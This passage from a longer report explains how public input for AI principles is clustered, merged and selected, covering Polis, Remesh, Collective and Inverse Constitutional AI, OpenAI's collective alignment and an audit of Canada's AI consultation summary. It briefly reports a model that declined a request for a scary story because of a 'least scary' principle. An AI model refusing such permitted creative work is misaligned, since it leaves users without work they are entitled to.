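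Majority rule can also hide conflicting priorities. If 60 of 100 people thought it wiser to alert someone about planned violence and 40 disagreed, the graph would contain the same arrow as if all 100 had agreed. "Wiser" also doesn't mean "comes first". Someone who would break a confidence to stop an attack may still think privacy matters a great deal in that situation.

The method's preferred solution is to find a third value that balances the other two, such as keeping confidences unless someone's life is in danger. This would be an improvement if the 40 people who put privacy first accepted it. If they didn't, the researchers would have to leave the conflict out or let the majority decide.

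### Vague statements and approval

A broader statement, such as "AI should respect privacy and keep people safe", would avoid the conflict. All 100 people in the example could approve of it, because it doesn't specify what to do about a planned attack.

In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) raise this concern about ten public participation projects that OpenAI funded, including the moral graph. They point out that agreed principles don't settle what to do when two of them conflict, and that values may become less useful for guiding action as they become more universal. For instance, Republicans and Democrats may both endorse the wisdom of elders, but their agreement doesn't determine how a language model should carry out an everyday task. Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar complaint about the principles from Collective Constitutional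 AI. Two of the funded teams tried more specific questions. Inclusive AI had people vote on which values to prioritise, and Case Law for AI asked for judgments on particular cases.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, proposed a way to measure how much a statement leaves open. Raters decide whether a policy permits a concrete case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case. Each rater's two answers are averaged into a number x, which is 1 if the policy clearly permits the case, 0 if it clearly prohibits it and 0.5 if the answers don't settle the matter. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the ambiguity for that case is

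d = 4x̄(1 − x̄),

and the policy's score is the average of d over all the cases. It runs from 0, when everyone reads the policy the same way, to 1, when the raters are evenly divided or nobody can tell what the policy implies.

Suppose an AI system reports a user's plan for an attack. All 100 raters approve of the broad statement, but they read their own priorities into it, so 60 think it permits the report and 40 think it prohibits it. Then d is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. If 98 of them think statement 4 permits the report, d for that statement is only about 0.08.

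Dong and colleagues expected ambiguous statements to win broader support, because people can postpone their disagreement over particular cases. They tested this on four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Language models wrote the cases and served as the raters. Polis had divided the participants in each conversation into two groups by their votes, and the researchers used the lower of the two groups' agreement rates to measure how broadly a statement was supported.

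More ambiguous statements did not get broader support in any of the four conversations. In the Austrian conversation about energy, they may have got less, with rank correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 across a range of reasonable thresholds for the minimum number of votes per statement.

This counts against the idea that vagueness reliably wins approval, but the test could have missed a modest effect. The language models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with human scores on 20 university speech policies, and nobody compared the two on the Polis statements. If the models' scores were equally noisy there, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as roughly 0.14. Each conversation had only 63 to 133 statements with enough votes, too few to reliably distinguish a correlation that small from zero. The analysis also didn't account for statement length.

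The team found a clearer pattern in data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements a small group might agree on. In a British experiment, participants rated these drafts on a seven-point scale. In groups that were divided at the start, more ambiguous drafts got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while the share who disagreed changed little. Vagueness apparently made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents. Much of this effect wouldn't show up on Polis, where strong and slight agreement both count as "agree".

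## Do deliberation platforms group texts or votes?

Polis, the best-known deliberation platform, groups people by how they vote and ignores the text of the statements. Other tools group the texts, and some combine texts and votes. The difference is easy to miss because most of these tools produce a map with clusters, and people use the word "embedding" for both kinds of map. In *Probably Approximately Consensus*, for instance, Blair and colleagues describe Polis as placing opinions in a space "derived through embedding and dimensionality reduction", but the coordinates of that space come from votes.

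### From votes to opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method. An organiser asks an open question, such as what should change in a town. Participants answer with short statements and vote on one another's statements, which appear one at a time. They can agree, disagree or pass. The software then works in five steps:

1. It builds a vote matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where 1 means agree, −1 disagree and 0 pass.
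2. It drops participants with fewer than seven votes and fills every missing vote with the average vote on that statement.
3. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which participants differ most, and plots everyone on the first two.
4. It moves people who cast few votes away from the centre, because all those averages would otherwise make them look like moderates. If there are C statements and a person voted on c of them, it multiplies their position by √(C/c).
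5. It runs k-means on the participants with K from 2 to 5 and keeps the number of groups that gives the best separation.

None of these steps uses the wording of the statements. Small and colleagues say that Polis makes "no use whatsoever of natural language processing", which is why it worked in Traditional Chinese without changes. The same calculation could handle votes on pictures or recordings.

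Polis also looks for statements that every group supports. If N people in group g voted on a statement and A of them agreed, it estimates the group's probability of agreeing as

P(g) = (1 + A) / (2 + N),

and the statement's score is the product of these estimates over all the groups:

score = P(1) × P(2) × … × P(K).

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in a group has voted. Suppose a conversation has a group of 80 people and a group of 20:

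| Statement | Large group | Small group | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 of 80 agree | 2 of 20 agree | 82% | 0.99 × 0.14 ≈ 0.13 |
| Y | 60 of 80 agree | 15 of 20 agree | 75% | 0.74 × 0.73 ≈ 0.54 |

X has more supporters, but Y scores four times as high. The formula is designed so that even one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score down, according to the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis. *Groups and consensus*, the documentation of another platform, describes a similar design that groups people by who agrees with whom and gives each group equal weight. One drawback of the Polis formula is that scores from different conversations aren't comparable, because support of 75% in every group gives about 0.56 with two groups but only 0.24 with five.

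Taiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The participants formed two groups, one for Uber and one against. The group against Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but it did not dispute that taxi services could improve. A program that compared only the texts might well have grouped these two criticisms of taxis together.

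### Two camps in a small vote matrix

Three of the invented statements about privacy show the difference between the two methods. Aiko wrote statement 1, "AI should keep what users tell it private." Carla wrote statement 2, which adds "not". Ben wrote statement 3, "My conversations must never be passed on." Dev wrote nothing and left before seeing statement 3. They voted as follows:

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
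|---|---|---|---|
| Aiko | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Carla | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dev | −1 | 1 | missing |

The average vote on statement 3 is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, so Polis would give Dev a vote of 1/3. (This ignores the seven-vote minimum.) The squared distance between two people is the sum of the squared differences between their votes:

Aiko and Ben: 0

Carla and Dev: 0² + 0² + (4/3)² ≈ 1.8

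Aiko and Dev: 2² + 2² + (2/3)² ≈ 8.4

Aiko and Carla: 2² + 2² + 2² = 12

With K = 2, k-means puts Aiko with Ben and Carla with Dev. Reducing the votes to two dimensions doesn't change the distances between them, because the votes on statements 1 and 2 are exact opposites. Moving Dev outward to make up for the missing vote doesn't change the groups.

Clustering the texts gives a different result. With the invented embeddings used earlier, the tightest grouping put statements 1 and 2 together and left statement 3 alone. This grouping would place Aiko with Carla, who disagrees with her about everything. It would put Ben, who agrees with Aiko about everything, in the other group and leave Dev out.

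The vote matrix also has a flaw, because it records Dev as mildly in favour of never passing conversations on, which Dev would probably reject. This does no harm here because Dev's other two votes are clear.

### When most of the votes are missing

Real vote matrices can be much emptier. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) reports that large conversations can have thousands of statements, while most participants vote on fewer than 100, so more than 90% of the votes may be missing. In the 119 conversations that Gelauff analysed, the amount of missing data depended heavily on how many statements the organisers admitted. The median participant voted on 93% of the statements available to them when there were few, but only 15% in open-ended conversations, where new statements kept arriving.

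The median open-ended conversation had 208 statements, and the median participant in such conversations cast 27 votes in their first session. If Polis picked statements at random, two such people would have voted on only three or four of the same statements (27 × 27/208 ≈ 3.5). For each of the remaining statements, at least one of the two votes compared would be an average. The real overlap is probably larger, since Polis shows some statements more often than others. The correction for missing votes would multiply each person's position by √(208/27), or about 2.8. The developers chose the square root after testing and acknowledge that it may overcorrect, because Polis tends to show the more divisive statements first.

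Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, also objects in principle to filling in missing votes, because this attributes to people attitudes they never expressed. He adds that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data. In the Uber conversation, the map's two dimensions captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation in votes, so people close together on the map could still disagree about many things.

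The seven-vote rule keeps the emptiest rows out of the matrix, but it also excludes participants with fewer than seven votes from the groups in the final report, unless they had voted on everything available or the conversation was very small. In Gelauff's data, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and only about 8.5% are known to have returned for a second.

K-means then assigns everyone who remains to a group, even someone who shares half the views of each group. It minimises the total squared distance between people and the centres of their groups, which can leave some individuals far from their own centre, as Grossi points out. He suggests fair clustering methods, which add requirements about how well the result represents individuals or groups.

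The number of groups is uncertain too. The software considers only two to five groups, so it normally reports at least two even if participants agree about nearly everything. It reported exactly two in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a figure. When he recomputed the number from the final votes under the same rules, it was the same as the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations, higher in 33 and lower in 9.

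The discrepancy arises because Polis updates its groups as votes come in, starting each time from the previous result. The outcome therefore depends partly on the order of events, and the exported data don't record all the intermediate steps. Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis once voting has closed, though he doesn't claim that his recomputed numbers are better. A report that "two camps emerged" on Polis is weak evidence that the participants were divided in two, unless the votes on individual statements also show that division.

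### Who chooses the statements

The wording of statements doesn't affect the calculation, but the choice of statements does. If the organiser in the example had asked only about things that all four people support, no camps would have appeared. If the organiser had added ten rewordings of statement 1, each would have become a column, and votes on privacy would have largely determined the map.

Organisers normally write some statements before the conversation opens so that the first participants have something to vote on. Conversations in Gelauff's data had a median of 23 of these seed statements. Their median share of the final statements was 17.6%, and the highest was 77%. Participants disagreed in 29.4% of their votes on seed statements, compared with 17.0% of their votes on other participants' statements. Principal component analysis emphasises differences between people's votes, so the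 seeds may shape the map more than their number suggests. Early statements also tend to collect more votes.

Organisers also decide which of the participants' statements to admit, and nobody can vote for a view they leave out. Across the open-ended conversations, they rejected 45% of submitted statements, though a few large conversations account for much of this, and the median rate was 30%. Many of the rejections may have been sensible. In the Uber conversation, for example, moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive.

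Finally, the software decides which statements people see. Its usual formula favours statements that have already won agreement. After ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with gets 121 times the priority of one everyone disagreed with, if the two separate participants on the map equally well. An unpopular opinion could therefore disappear from view before its supporters arrive. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave all statements the same priority, so conversations from that period may not be comparable with earlier ones.

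### Why platforms still turn to text

A new statement has no votes, so a vote matrix contains no information about who would support it. Polis therefore gives new statements extra priority, which shrinks as votes arrive. That works for short statements, but few residents would read and vote on a useful number of long free-text answers, such as the longest in Hiroshima's survey.

Unlike a vote, text can also contain the reasons behind a view, as Grossi notes. Another motive is to save labor, since a successful Polis conversation takes dozens of hours of human work to interpret, according to the 2023 paper by Small and colleagues. The developers avoided language processing when they built the platform in about 2012 because they considered it too unreliable for nuance in short texts, but they changed their minds because of large language models.

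One modest use of text is to reduce duplicate statements. In 2021, Small and colleagues suggested showing people similar existing statements while they type, so that they could vote on those instead of submitting another. Confusing a statement with its negation would do little harm here, because someone typing statement 2 would see statement 1 and could vote "disagree".

### Topics on top of votes

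Newer versions of Polis sort statements by topic. In an early experiment, the developers gave Anthropic's Claude the statements from a conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, about how to improve the area. Claude sorted them under headings such as "Infrastructure and Development", with subtopics such as housing and transportation. *Polis 2.0 Pipeline*, a public notebook that runs code from the newer version, instead embeds the statements, reduces the embeddings' dimensions with UMAP and clusters them at several levels of detail.

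This process uses embeddings to group statements by topic. Votes still define agreement between participants. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* explains that Polis forms opinion groups from "similarity of responses", meaning votes.

When a report groups statements by topic and averages the votes within each topic, opponents can again look alike. Aiko and Carla, for example, each agree with a different one of statements 1 and 2. A report can avoid this by measuring how divided people are on each statement before averaging over the topic.

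Similarly, in Bowling Green, Claude summarised the votes of the two opinion groups and wrote that one group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis". As the developers acknowledge, this doesn't make clear which side the group was on. Its members might have rejected treatment programmes, harsher sentences or the idea that there was a crisis. A later model, which could take in the whole conversation with each group's votes, produced a better summary, in which one group wanted to treat addiction as a health issue and the other was more in favour of harsher sentences for drug users.

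### How Remesh estimates missing votes

Text has a larger role on Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding. Each participant answers a question in their own words and votes on a few other people's answers, which leaves most of the vote matrix empty. Remesh predicts the missing votes with a model that combines embeddings and latent factors (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026, *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*).

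Latent factors are numbers that a program learns from votes. Typically, the program gives each participant and each statement a short list of these numbers, then adjusts the lists until people's numbers match those of the statements they approved of. This works well when a statement has many votes, and embeddings help when it has few because the program can also use votes on statements with similar text.

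In a model like this, embeddings help decide who counts as agreeing. Suppose Aiko has approved of statement 1 and nobody has yet voted on statement 2. The two statements have a similarity of 0.84 in the invented embeddings, so a model relying on text alone would predict that Aiko approves of statement 2. Once a few people have voted on both statements, the latent factors can correct this mistake. The text therefore matters most when there are few votes, but Blair and colleagues found that similarity to a participant's own words predicts Remesh votes only weakly.

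The estimates also affect which statements Remesh reports. After filling the matrix, it selects representative statements, favouring those supported by groups that usually disagree. If the model wrongly predicts that people like Aiko approve of statement 2, that statement could appear to be common ground. Remesh's method is more sophisticated than filling gaps with averages, but Grossi's objection still applies because the method attributes views to people who never expressed them.

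The Polis developers have tested a different way to predict votes, giving a language model a participant's earlier votes and asking whether that person would agree with another statement. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, so when it gave a 90% chance of agreement, people agreed about 90% of the time. But a model can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about particular kinds of people, and Small and colleagues warn that it may misrepresent participants with unusual combinations of views. They suggest reporting real and estimated votes side by side, and they reject any use of predictions to replace human participants.

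### Tools with only texts to group

Some tools collect no votes, so they have to rely on text alone. The page *Talk to the City* describes an open-source tool for analysing public input that "arranges similar arguments into clusters" and summarises people's opinions. The arguments in a cluster may share an opinion or only a subject, depending on what "similar" means.

Kouchou AI, the Japanese tool that Hiroshima and Iwate used, also forms its groups from text alone. It has no equivalent of the Polis score for agreement across groups, because residents don't respond to each other's answers.

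EU ORBIS, a European research project, generates policy recommendations from clusters of "similar feedback". Its software takes data from Polis and another discussion platform, BCAUSE, and clusters it with fuzzy c-means, which lets a point belong partly to several clusters. If "similar" refers to votes, the clusters provide evidence of who supports what, but if it refers to wording, someone still has to check whether the people in a cluster want what is recommended.

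## How have public principles for AI been merged and selected?

Some projects turn public input into a list of principles for training a language model. This list, often called a constitution, has to be fairly short, so a person or an algorithm must decide which of the many statements mean the same thing. A mistake can affect everyone who uses the model.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants were representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography, but only people who had read about or discussed generative AI could take part. They used a version of Polis and had to vote on 30 statements before adding any of their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

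According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, the researchers decided which statements said the same thing at three points:

1. During moderation, they removed duplicates, along with statements that were irrelevant, offensive or unintelligible. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of those submitted.
2. After the voting, two people independently divided the statements into distinct ideas and resolved their differences by consensus.
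3. Three people then did the same to merge the selected statements that repeated one another.

The paper describes the second and third steps as manual and moderation as involving "a certain amount of judgment". It doesn't mention embeddings.

Participants formed two groups, and the team chose statements by the Polis score for agreement across groups, which multiplies together the estimated shares that agree in each group. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had as many ideas as Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95. The lowest accepted score was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in each group (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72).

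This cut-off depended on which statements the team counted as the same idea. If they had treated more statements as repetitions, they would have gone further down the list to reach 95, and less popular statements would have entered the constitution.

The final merging produced 75 principles and was meant to stop an idea from getting extra weight in training just because several people had submitted it. The team kept some statements on the same topic separate. For example, they reduced nine statements about the relationship between humans and AI to five, keeping respect for human autonomy separate from a ban on ruling humans. A program that kept one statement per cluster could easily have reduced all nine to one.

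Merging the statements lost some details. One participant had asked for facts and "all possible solutions to questions", but the merged statement covers only facts and accuracy. Rewording the statements as training instructions changed them too. Someone wrote "Never sexually harass", which moderators expanded into a full sentence about AI and users. The final principle is to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users", which turns a ban into a comparison between two responses. Participants never voted on the merged or reworded versions.

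Voting came before merging, which limited the damage a bad merge could do. If 85% of a group supports one statement and 85% supports another, at least 70% supports both. For the same reason, a statement and its opposite could hardly both reach the cut-off. Two of the organisers' seed statements were nearly opposite, with one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. An embedding model might well have placed them close together, but the team left both out because neither had enough support across the groups. This conflict is recorded in the paper's appendix but not in the constitution.

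Mistakes in moderation are harder to correct because nobody can vote on a statement that moderators have removed. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. They would probably have removed "AI should alert someone when a user plans violence" for the same reason. The constitution includes an instruction to prefer the response that "least invades privacy", but not the conflicting priority of alerting someone to planned violence.

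### What the public constitution changed

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's and the other with the company's. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Raters found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred the company's version for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which is equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

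These results don't show the effect of any particular merge, because they compare whole constitutions that share roughly half their concepts. But one principle may be enough to change a response. The public constitution includes a principle to choose the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution declined, while the one trained on the company's constitution wrote the story.

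The researchers also report low polarisation. For each statement, they calculated

1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|,

which is 0 if everyone votes the same way and 1 if the two sides are equal. The median was 0.25, the value for a statement with, say, 80% agreeing, 5% disagreeing and 15% passing. People therefore mostly agreed on the individual statements. The team did not ask them which principle should come first in a conflict, and left such trade-offs to the model.

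### Inferring principles from choices

Another approach starts from people's choices between two chatbot responses, which developers already collect in large numbers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to find a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce those choices. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair of responses and suggests rules that might explain the choice.
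2. An embedding model converts the rules into points, and k-means groups them.
3. The program draws one rule at random from each cluster and discards the rest.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to the pairs and says which response it favours, if either.
5. The program ranks the rules by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the best.

This method treats rules with similar embeddings as equivalent before any rule has been tested. The pool is also likely to contain opposites, because one of the two standard prompts is used to generate rules that select bad responses. For instance, a model might generate both "select the more concise response" and "select the overly lengthy response".

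Testing can distinguish such rules if both reach that step. In a study of possible biases, Findeis and colleagues used 400 clusters, and rules favouring long responses survived alongside rules favouring concise ones. The table shows how often each rule matched people's choices in the pairs it applied to.

| Rule: select the response that … | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" | 52.2% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
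| "is more concise and structured" | 47.4% | 42.9% | 42.7% |

In each dataset, the two figures add up to about 100%, as they should for opposite rules. On the 5,115 choices from Chatbot Arena, the rule for long responses was right about 700 more times than it was wrong, and the reverse was true of the rule for concise responses. The ranking would therefore keep the first rule and drop the second.

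But testing can't repair a cluster that mixes opposite rules. If a cluster contains seven rules favouring longer responses and three favouring shorter ones, the program has a 30% chance of drawing one of the three. That rule then fails the test, and the constitution has no rule about length unless another cluster contains one for longer responses. Findeis and colleagues warn that with too few clusters, good principles may never be tested, but they don't report how often opposite rules shared a cluster.

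A very low score could reveal the mistake, because if a rule is wrong 57% of the time, its opposite is right that often. The method discards such rules instead of reversing them.

Opposing preferences can disappear even when the clustering is perfect. If half of the choices favour short responses and half favour long ones, a rule favouring either length predicts the choices no better than chance. The program therefore drops both rules, even if everyone cares about length. With a 57–43 split, it keeps the majority's rule, and the constitution omits the minority's preference.

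Separate constitutions for different groups can preserve such a disagreement. Findeis and colleagues tried this with two groups born in different regions, whose favourite models differed. The first group's constitutions mostly favoured concise responses, while the second group's often favoured more detail. A constitution made from the first group's choices reproduced 77% of them but only 38% of the second group's, which is worse than guessing. The samples were small (30 and 80 pairs), and the researchers tested each constitution on the same choices they had used to write it, so the 77% is probably too high. They also had to know in advance which groups to separate.

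One experiment ran the method without removing duplicates. Across four datasets, agreement with the original choices changed by −6.7, +1.7, −0.5 and +3.6 percentage points, all small compared with the variation between runs. Skipping the tests and the filtering reduced agreement by 23 to 53 points. Removing duplicates keeps the list short and the cost down, but it didn't consistently make the constitution more accurate here.

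### Better ways to choose from a cluster

Later versions changed how the program picks a principle from each cluster. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) takes the one closest to the cluster's centre instead of a random one. This avoids oddly specific principles but may exclude minority views more systematically. If seven of a cluster's ten principles favour longer responses, the centre will probably lie closer to those seven, so one of the other three would rarely be chosen. A random draw would choose one of the three 30% of the time.

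Bell and colleagues take the five principles nearest the centre and have a language model summarise them. The model could detect a contradiction if both sides were among the five. For values that people wrote themselves, the team uses proportionally fair clustering, which is meant to keep different groups' values represented. They set the maximum number of clusters by assuming that each should represent at least three statements, so a value that only one or two people mention may still disappear. In a survey, people preferred the resulting constitution to one made by Inverse Constitutional AI. The survey is useful for comparing the finished lists, but it doesn't test whether the merges were right.

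Principles can also be compared by how they vote instead of how they are worded. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, build a constitution by repeatedly adding the principle that most improves the majority vote of those already chosen. A near-copy of a chosen principle adds little because it votes the same way, while an opposite votes the other way and can't be mistaken for a copy. But for the original method, they first used k-means on embeddings to reduce 400 candidates to 100, which could remove an important principle before selection began.

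ICAI+, an improved version of the original method, tests candidate principles early and rewrites those with middling accuracy. It produced more varied principles on one dataset, where the original method had produced a single dominant cluster. But like the original, it discards principles with low accuracy, including any that reliably predict the opposite of what people chose.

*C3AI* (2025) uses statistical measures of redundancy and stability to reduce 185 principles to 14. That makes a constitution easier to use, but a principle that doesn't fit the general pattern could be a minority's main concern.

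### Recursive Public and the Democratic Inputs grants

OpenAI has also paid others to experiment with public input. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Moats and Ganguly found that almost all the projects were variations on Polis.

One of them was Recursive Public, by the policy institute Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute. mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024) recounts that the project's consultations asked what should top the AI agenda, and whether AI should follow specific principles on matters such as human rights and cultural differences. The three organisations' *Recursive Public* describes a pilot in which about 1,000 people voted on Polis, while language models helped to map consensus and groups.

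The project's map, made with *Talk to the City*, lets readers filter the clustered arguments by level of consensus, but those who select only high-consensus arguments won't see the minority's.

Recursive Public was also designed to pass information back and forth between decision-makers and communities over time. Participants could then object to a misleading summary in a later round, if the organisers showed them which statements it combined.

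Moats and Ganguly question the assumption behind many of these projects that principles should have consensus. A search for consensus tends to leave out subjects on which people disagree, even when an AI system has to act on them. Revel and Pénigaud similarly point out that favouring statements supported by otherwise dissimilar people is the designers' choice.

Some teams let participants judge the result, as the moral graph project did with its merged values. Rappler reported that another team, Collective Dialogues, found that people considered a process more trustworthy if it combined AI with other steps, such as expert curation or a final vote. Voters can reject badly merged wording in a final vote, though the majority may not notice that a minority's exception is missing.

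### OpenAI's collective alignment

In 2025, OpenAI compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible responses to each prompt and explaining their ranking. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that a language model applying the Model Spec to the same responses agreed with participants about 80% of the time.

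That average doesn't show whether everyone disagreed on a few subjects or some people disagreed far more often than others. OpenAI found that the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. It published the data, so other researchers can look for differences between groups.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested a change and tested whether it brought the Model Spec closer to people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model judged whether each participant's explanation supported, contradicted or didn't address each proposal. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people would value a response that picked up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.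 The automated method missed this preference.

The second method is a good way to detect a false merge, because an explanation can count against a proposal on the same topic. But the test depends on how accurately the model interprets the explanations. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with participants, and that people judged responses without weighing one principle against another. It also focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreement among participants to future research. Internal reviewers then decided which changes to adopt.

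An earlier OpenAI post described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Asking participants about the rules would be a more direct check on whether OpenAI had understood the participants. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment.

### Who decides that two statements match

A project can select a statement without merging any, as *Polis Deliberation Mirror*, a small civic exercise, did in March 2026. In it, 62 people cast 671 votes on 20 statements about acceptable uses of AI. The site chose its lead statement using both overall support and support in the least favourable of three opinion groups. The winner, about teaching children to question what AI tells them, had 94% support overall and 88% in that group. The groups averaged about 21 people, so a few votes could change the lower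 figure considerably, but it does measure support for a sentence that people actually read.

The designs differ mainly in what they compare and in whether participants see the result:

| Design | What decides a match | Who or what compares | Can participants contest a merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Meaning of the statements | Researchers | No, but the paper publishes the merges |
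| Inverse Constitutional AI | Embeddings of inferred rules | K-means, then a random draw | No, the choices come from existing datasets |
| Bell and colleagues | Embeddings of principles | Clustering, then a language model's summary | No, the statements come from existing datasets |
| Recursive Public | Text for themes, votes for agreement | Software and participants | Possibly, in a later round |
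| OpenAI's collective alignment | Rankings and written explanations | A reasoning model or a researcher, then internal reviewers | No, participants did not check the final proposals |
| *Polis Deliberation Mirror* | Votes on whole statements | Participants | The lead statement is not a merge |

### Lost exceptions and cancelled conflicts

Merging a statement with its opposite is the most obvious error, but not always the most harmful. Suppose a moderator mistakes "AI should not keep what users tell it private" for a duplicate of "AI should keep what users tell it private" and removes it before the vote. Its author can still vote against the remaining statement, so the conflict will show up in the votes.

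Merging a statement with a qualified version of itself does more lasting damage. Suppose that 20 of 100 participants want AI to keep confidences unless someone's life is in danger, and a moderator removes their statement as a duplicate of "AI should keep confidences." Some of the 20 may vote for the general rule, as people who want absolute secrecy would, and others may vote against it, as people who want no secrecy would. Nobody can then recover the exception from the vote matrix, only from the original text or by asking its author.

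Without votes on the original statements, even a merge of direct opposites can go unnoticed. Inverse Constitutional AI tests how well the surviving rule predicts choices, but this doesn't reveal what else was in the cluster. Researchers could check for such merges by keeping the discarded rules and testing a sample of them. Collective Constitutional AI published its list of merges, so outsiders can look for lost details among the statements that passed the vote, but the list doesn't cover statements that moderators removed earlier.

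A conflict between principles can also remain after every merge, with no agreed way to resolve it. Clifford and colleagues tested how much the outcome then depends on who or what applies the list. They compared a language-model judge using the principles with a simple majority vote among the same principles, and the two methods chose the same response only 73% of the time. With the improved principles of ICAI+, they agreed 78% of the time.

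Language models also differed in how they interpreted a single principle. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they chose the same response about 72% of the time, compared with about 81% when one model repeated the task. Two companies could therefore adopt the same public constitution and train models that settle its conflicts differently, in ways the public never chose.

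## Can similarity show whether a summary represents the people consulted?

A government that receives thousands of written answers usually publishes a short summary, and respondents may want to know whether it includes their views. Embeddings can be used as a quick check. Software compares the embedding of each answer with that of each sentence in the summary, and flags the people whose answers are far from every sentence.

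A researcher has applied this check to a Canadian consultation. In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department, asked the public 26 questions about the country's next AI strategy. More than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 responses. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) explains that several language models sorted the responses into themes, people reviewed the results, and staff used the output to draft the report. ISED also published the raw responses. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that this openness allowed outsiders to check ISED's work.

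### The coverage score

*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) audits the official summaries of two topics, "education and skills" and "safe AI and public trust". Each summary is six sentences long. Mahajan joined each person's answers on a topic into one text and removed texts that were off-topic, mostly French or shorter than five words. This left 2,496 texts on education and 2,757 on trust. They come from 2,861 people, 2,392 of whom appear in both sets.

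A person's coverage score is the highest cosine similarity between their text and any summary sentence:

c(i) = max[ cos(eᵢ, s₁), cos(eᵢ, s₂), …, cos(eᵢ, s₆) ],

where eᵢ is the embedding of person i's text and s₁ to s₆ are the embeddings of the six sentences. A person counts as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average, which put the threshold at 0.39 for education and 0.42 for trust.

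To build a random-participant baseline, Mahajan drew six participants at random 2,000 times, each time treating their texts as the summary and recalculating everyone's coverage.

| | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage by the official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage by six random participants | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Difference | −9.1% | −8.0% |
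| People who count as excluded | 16.9% | 15.3% |

The exclusion rates are a poor measure of the summaries' quality. People count as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average, and on a bell curve about 16% of scores always are. If a better summary raised everyone's score by 0.2, the threshold would also rise by 0.2, and the same people would count as excluded.

The comparison with random participants is more informative, but it favours the participants. They write in a similar conversational style, and each participant's text can touch on all three questions that ISED asked about the topic. A summary sentence is in official prose and usually makes one or two points. Mahajan's methods include a restyled version of the official summary, meant to separate the effects of vocabulary and content, but the main text gives no result for it. Some of the 8–9% gap may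 therefore be due to style.

### Who counts as excluded

Mahajan also clustered the texts with k-means and had GPT-4o-mini name the clusters. Exclusion rates varied enormously:

| Topic | Cluster | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
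| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |
| Education | Critique of educational technology implementation | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills for the digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |

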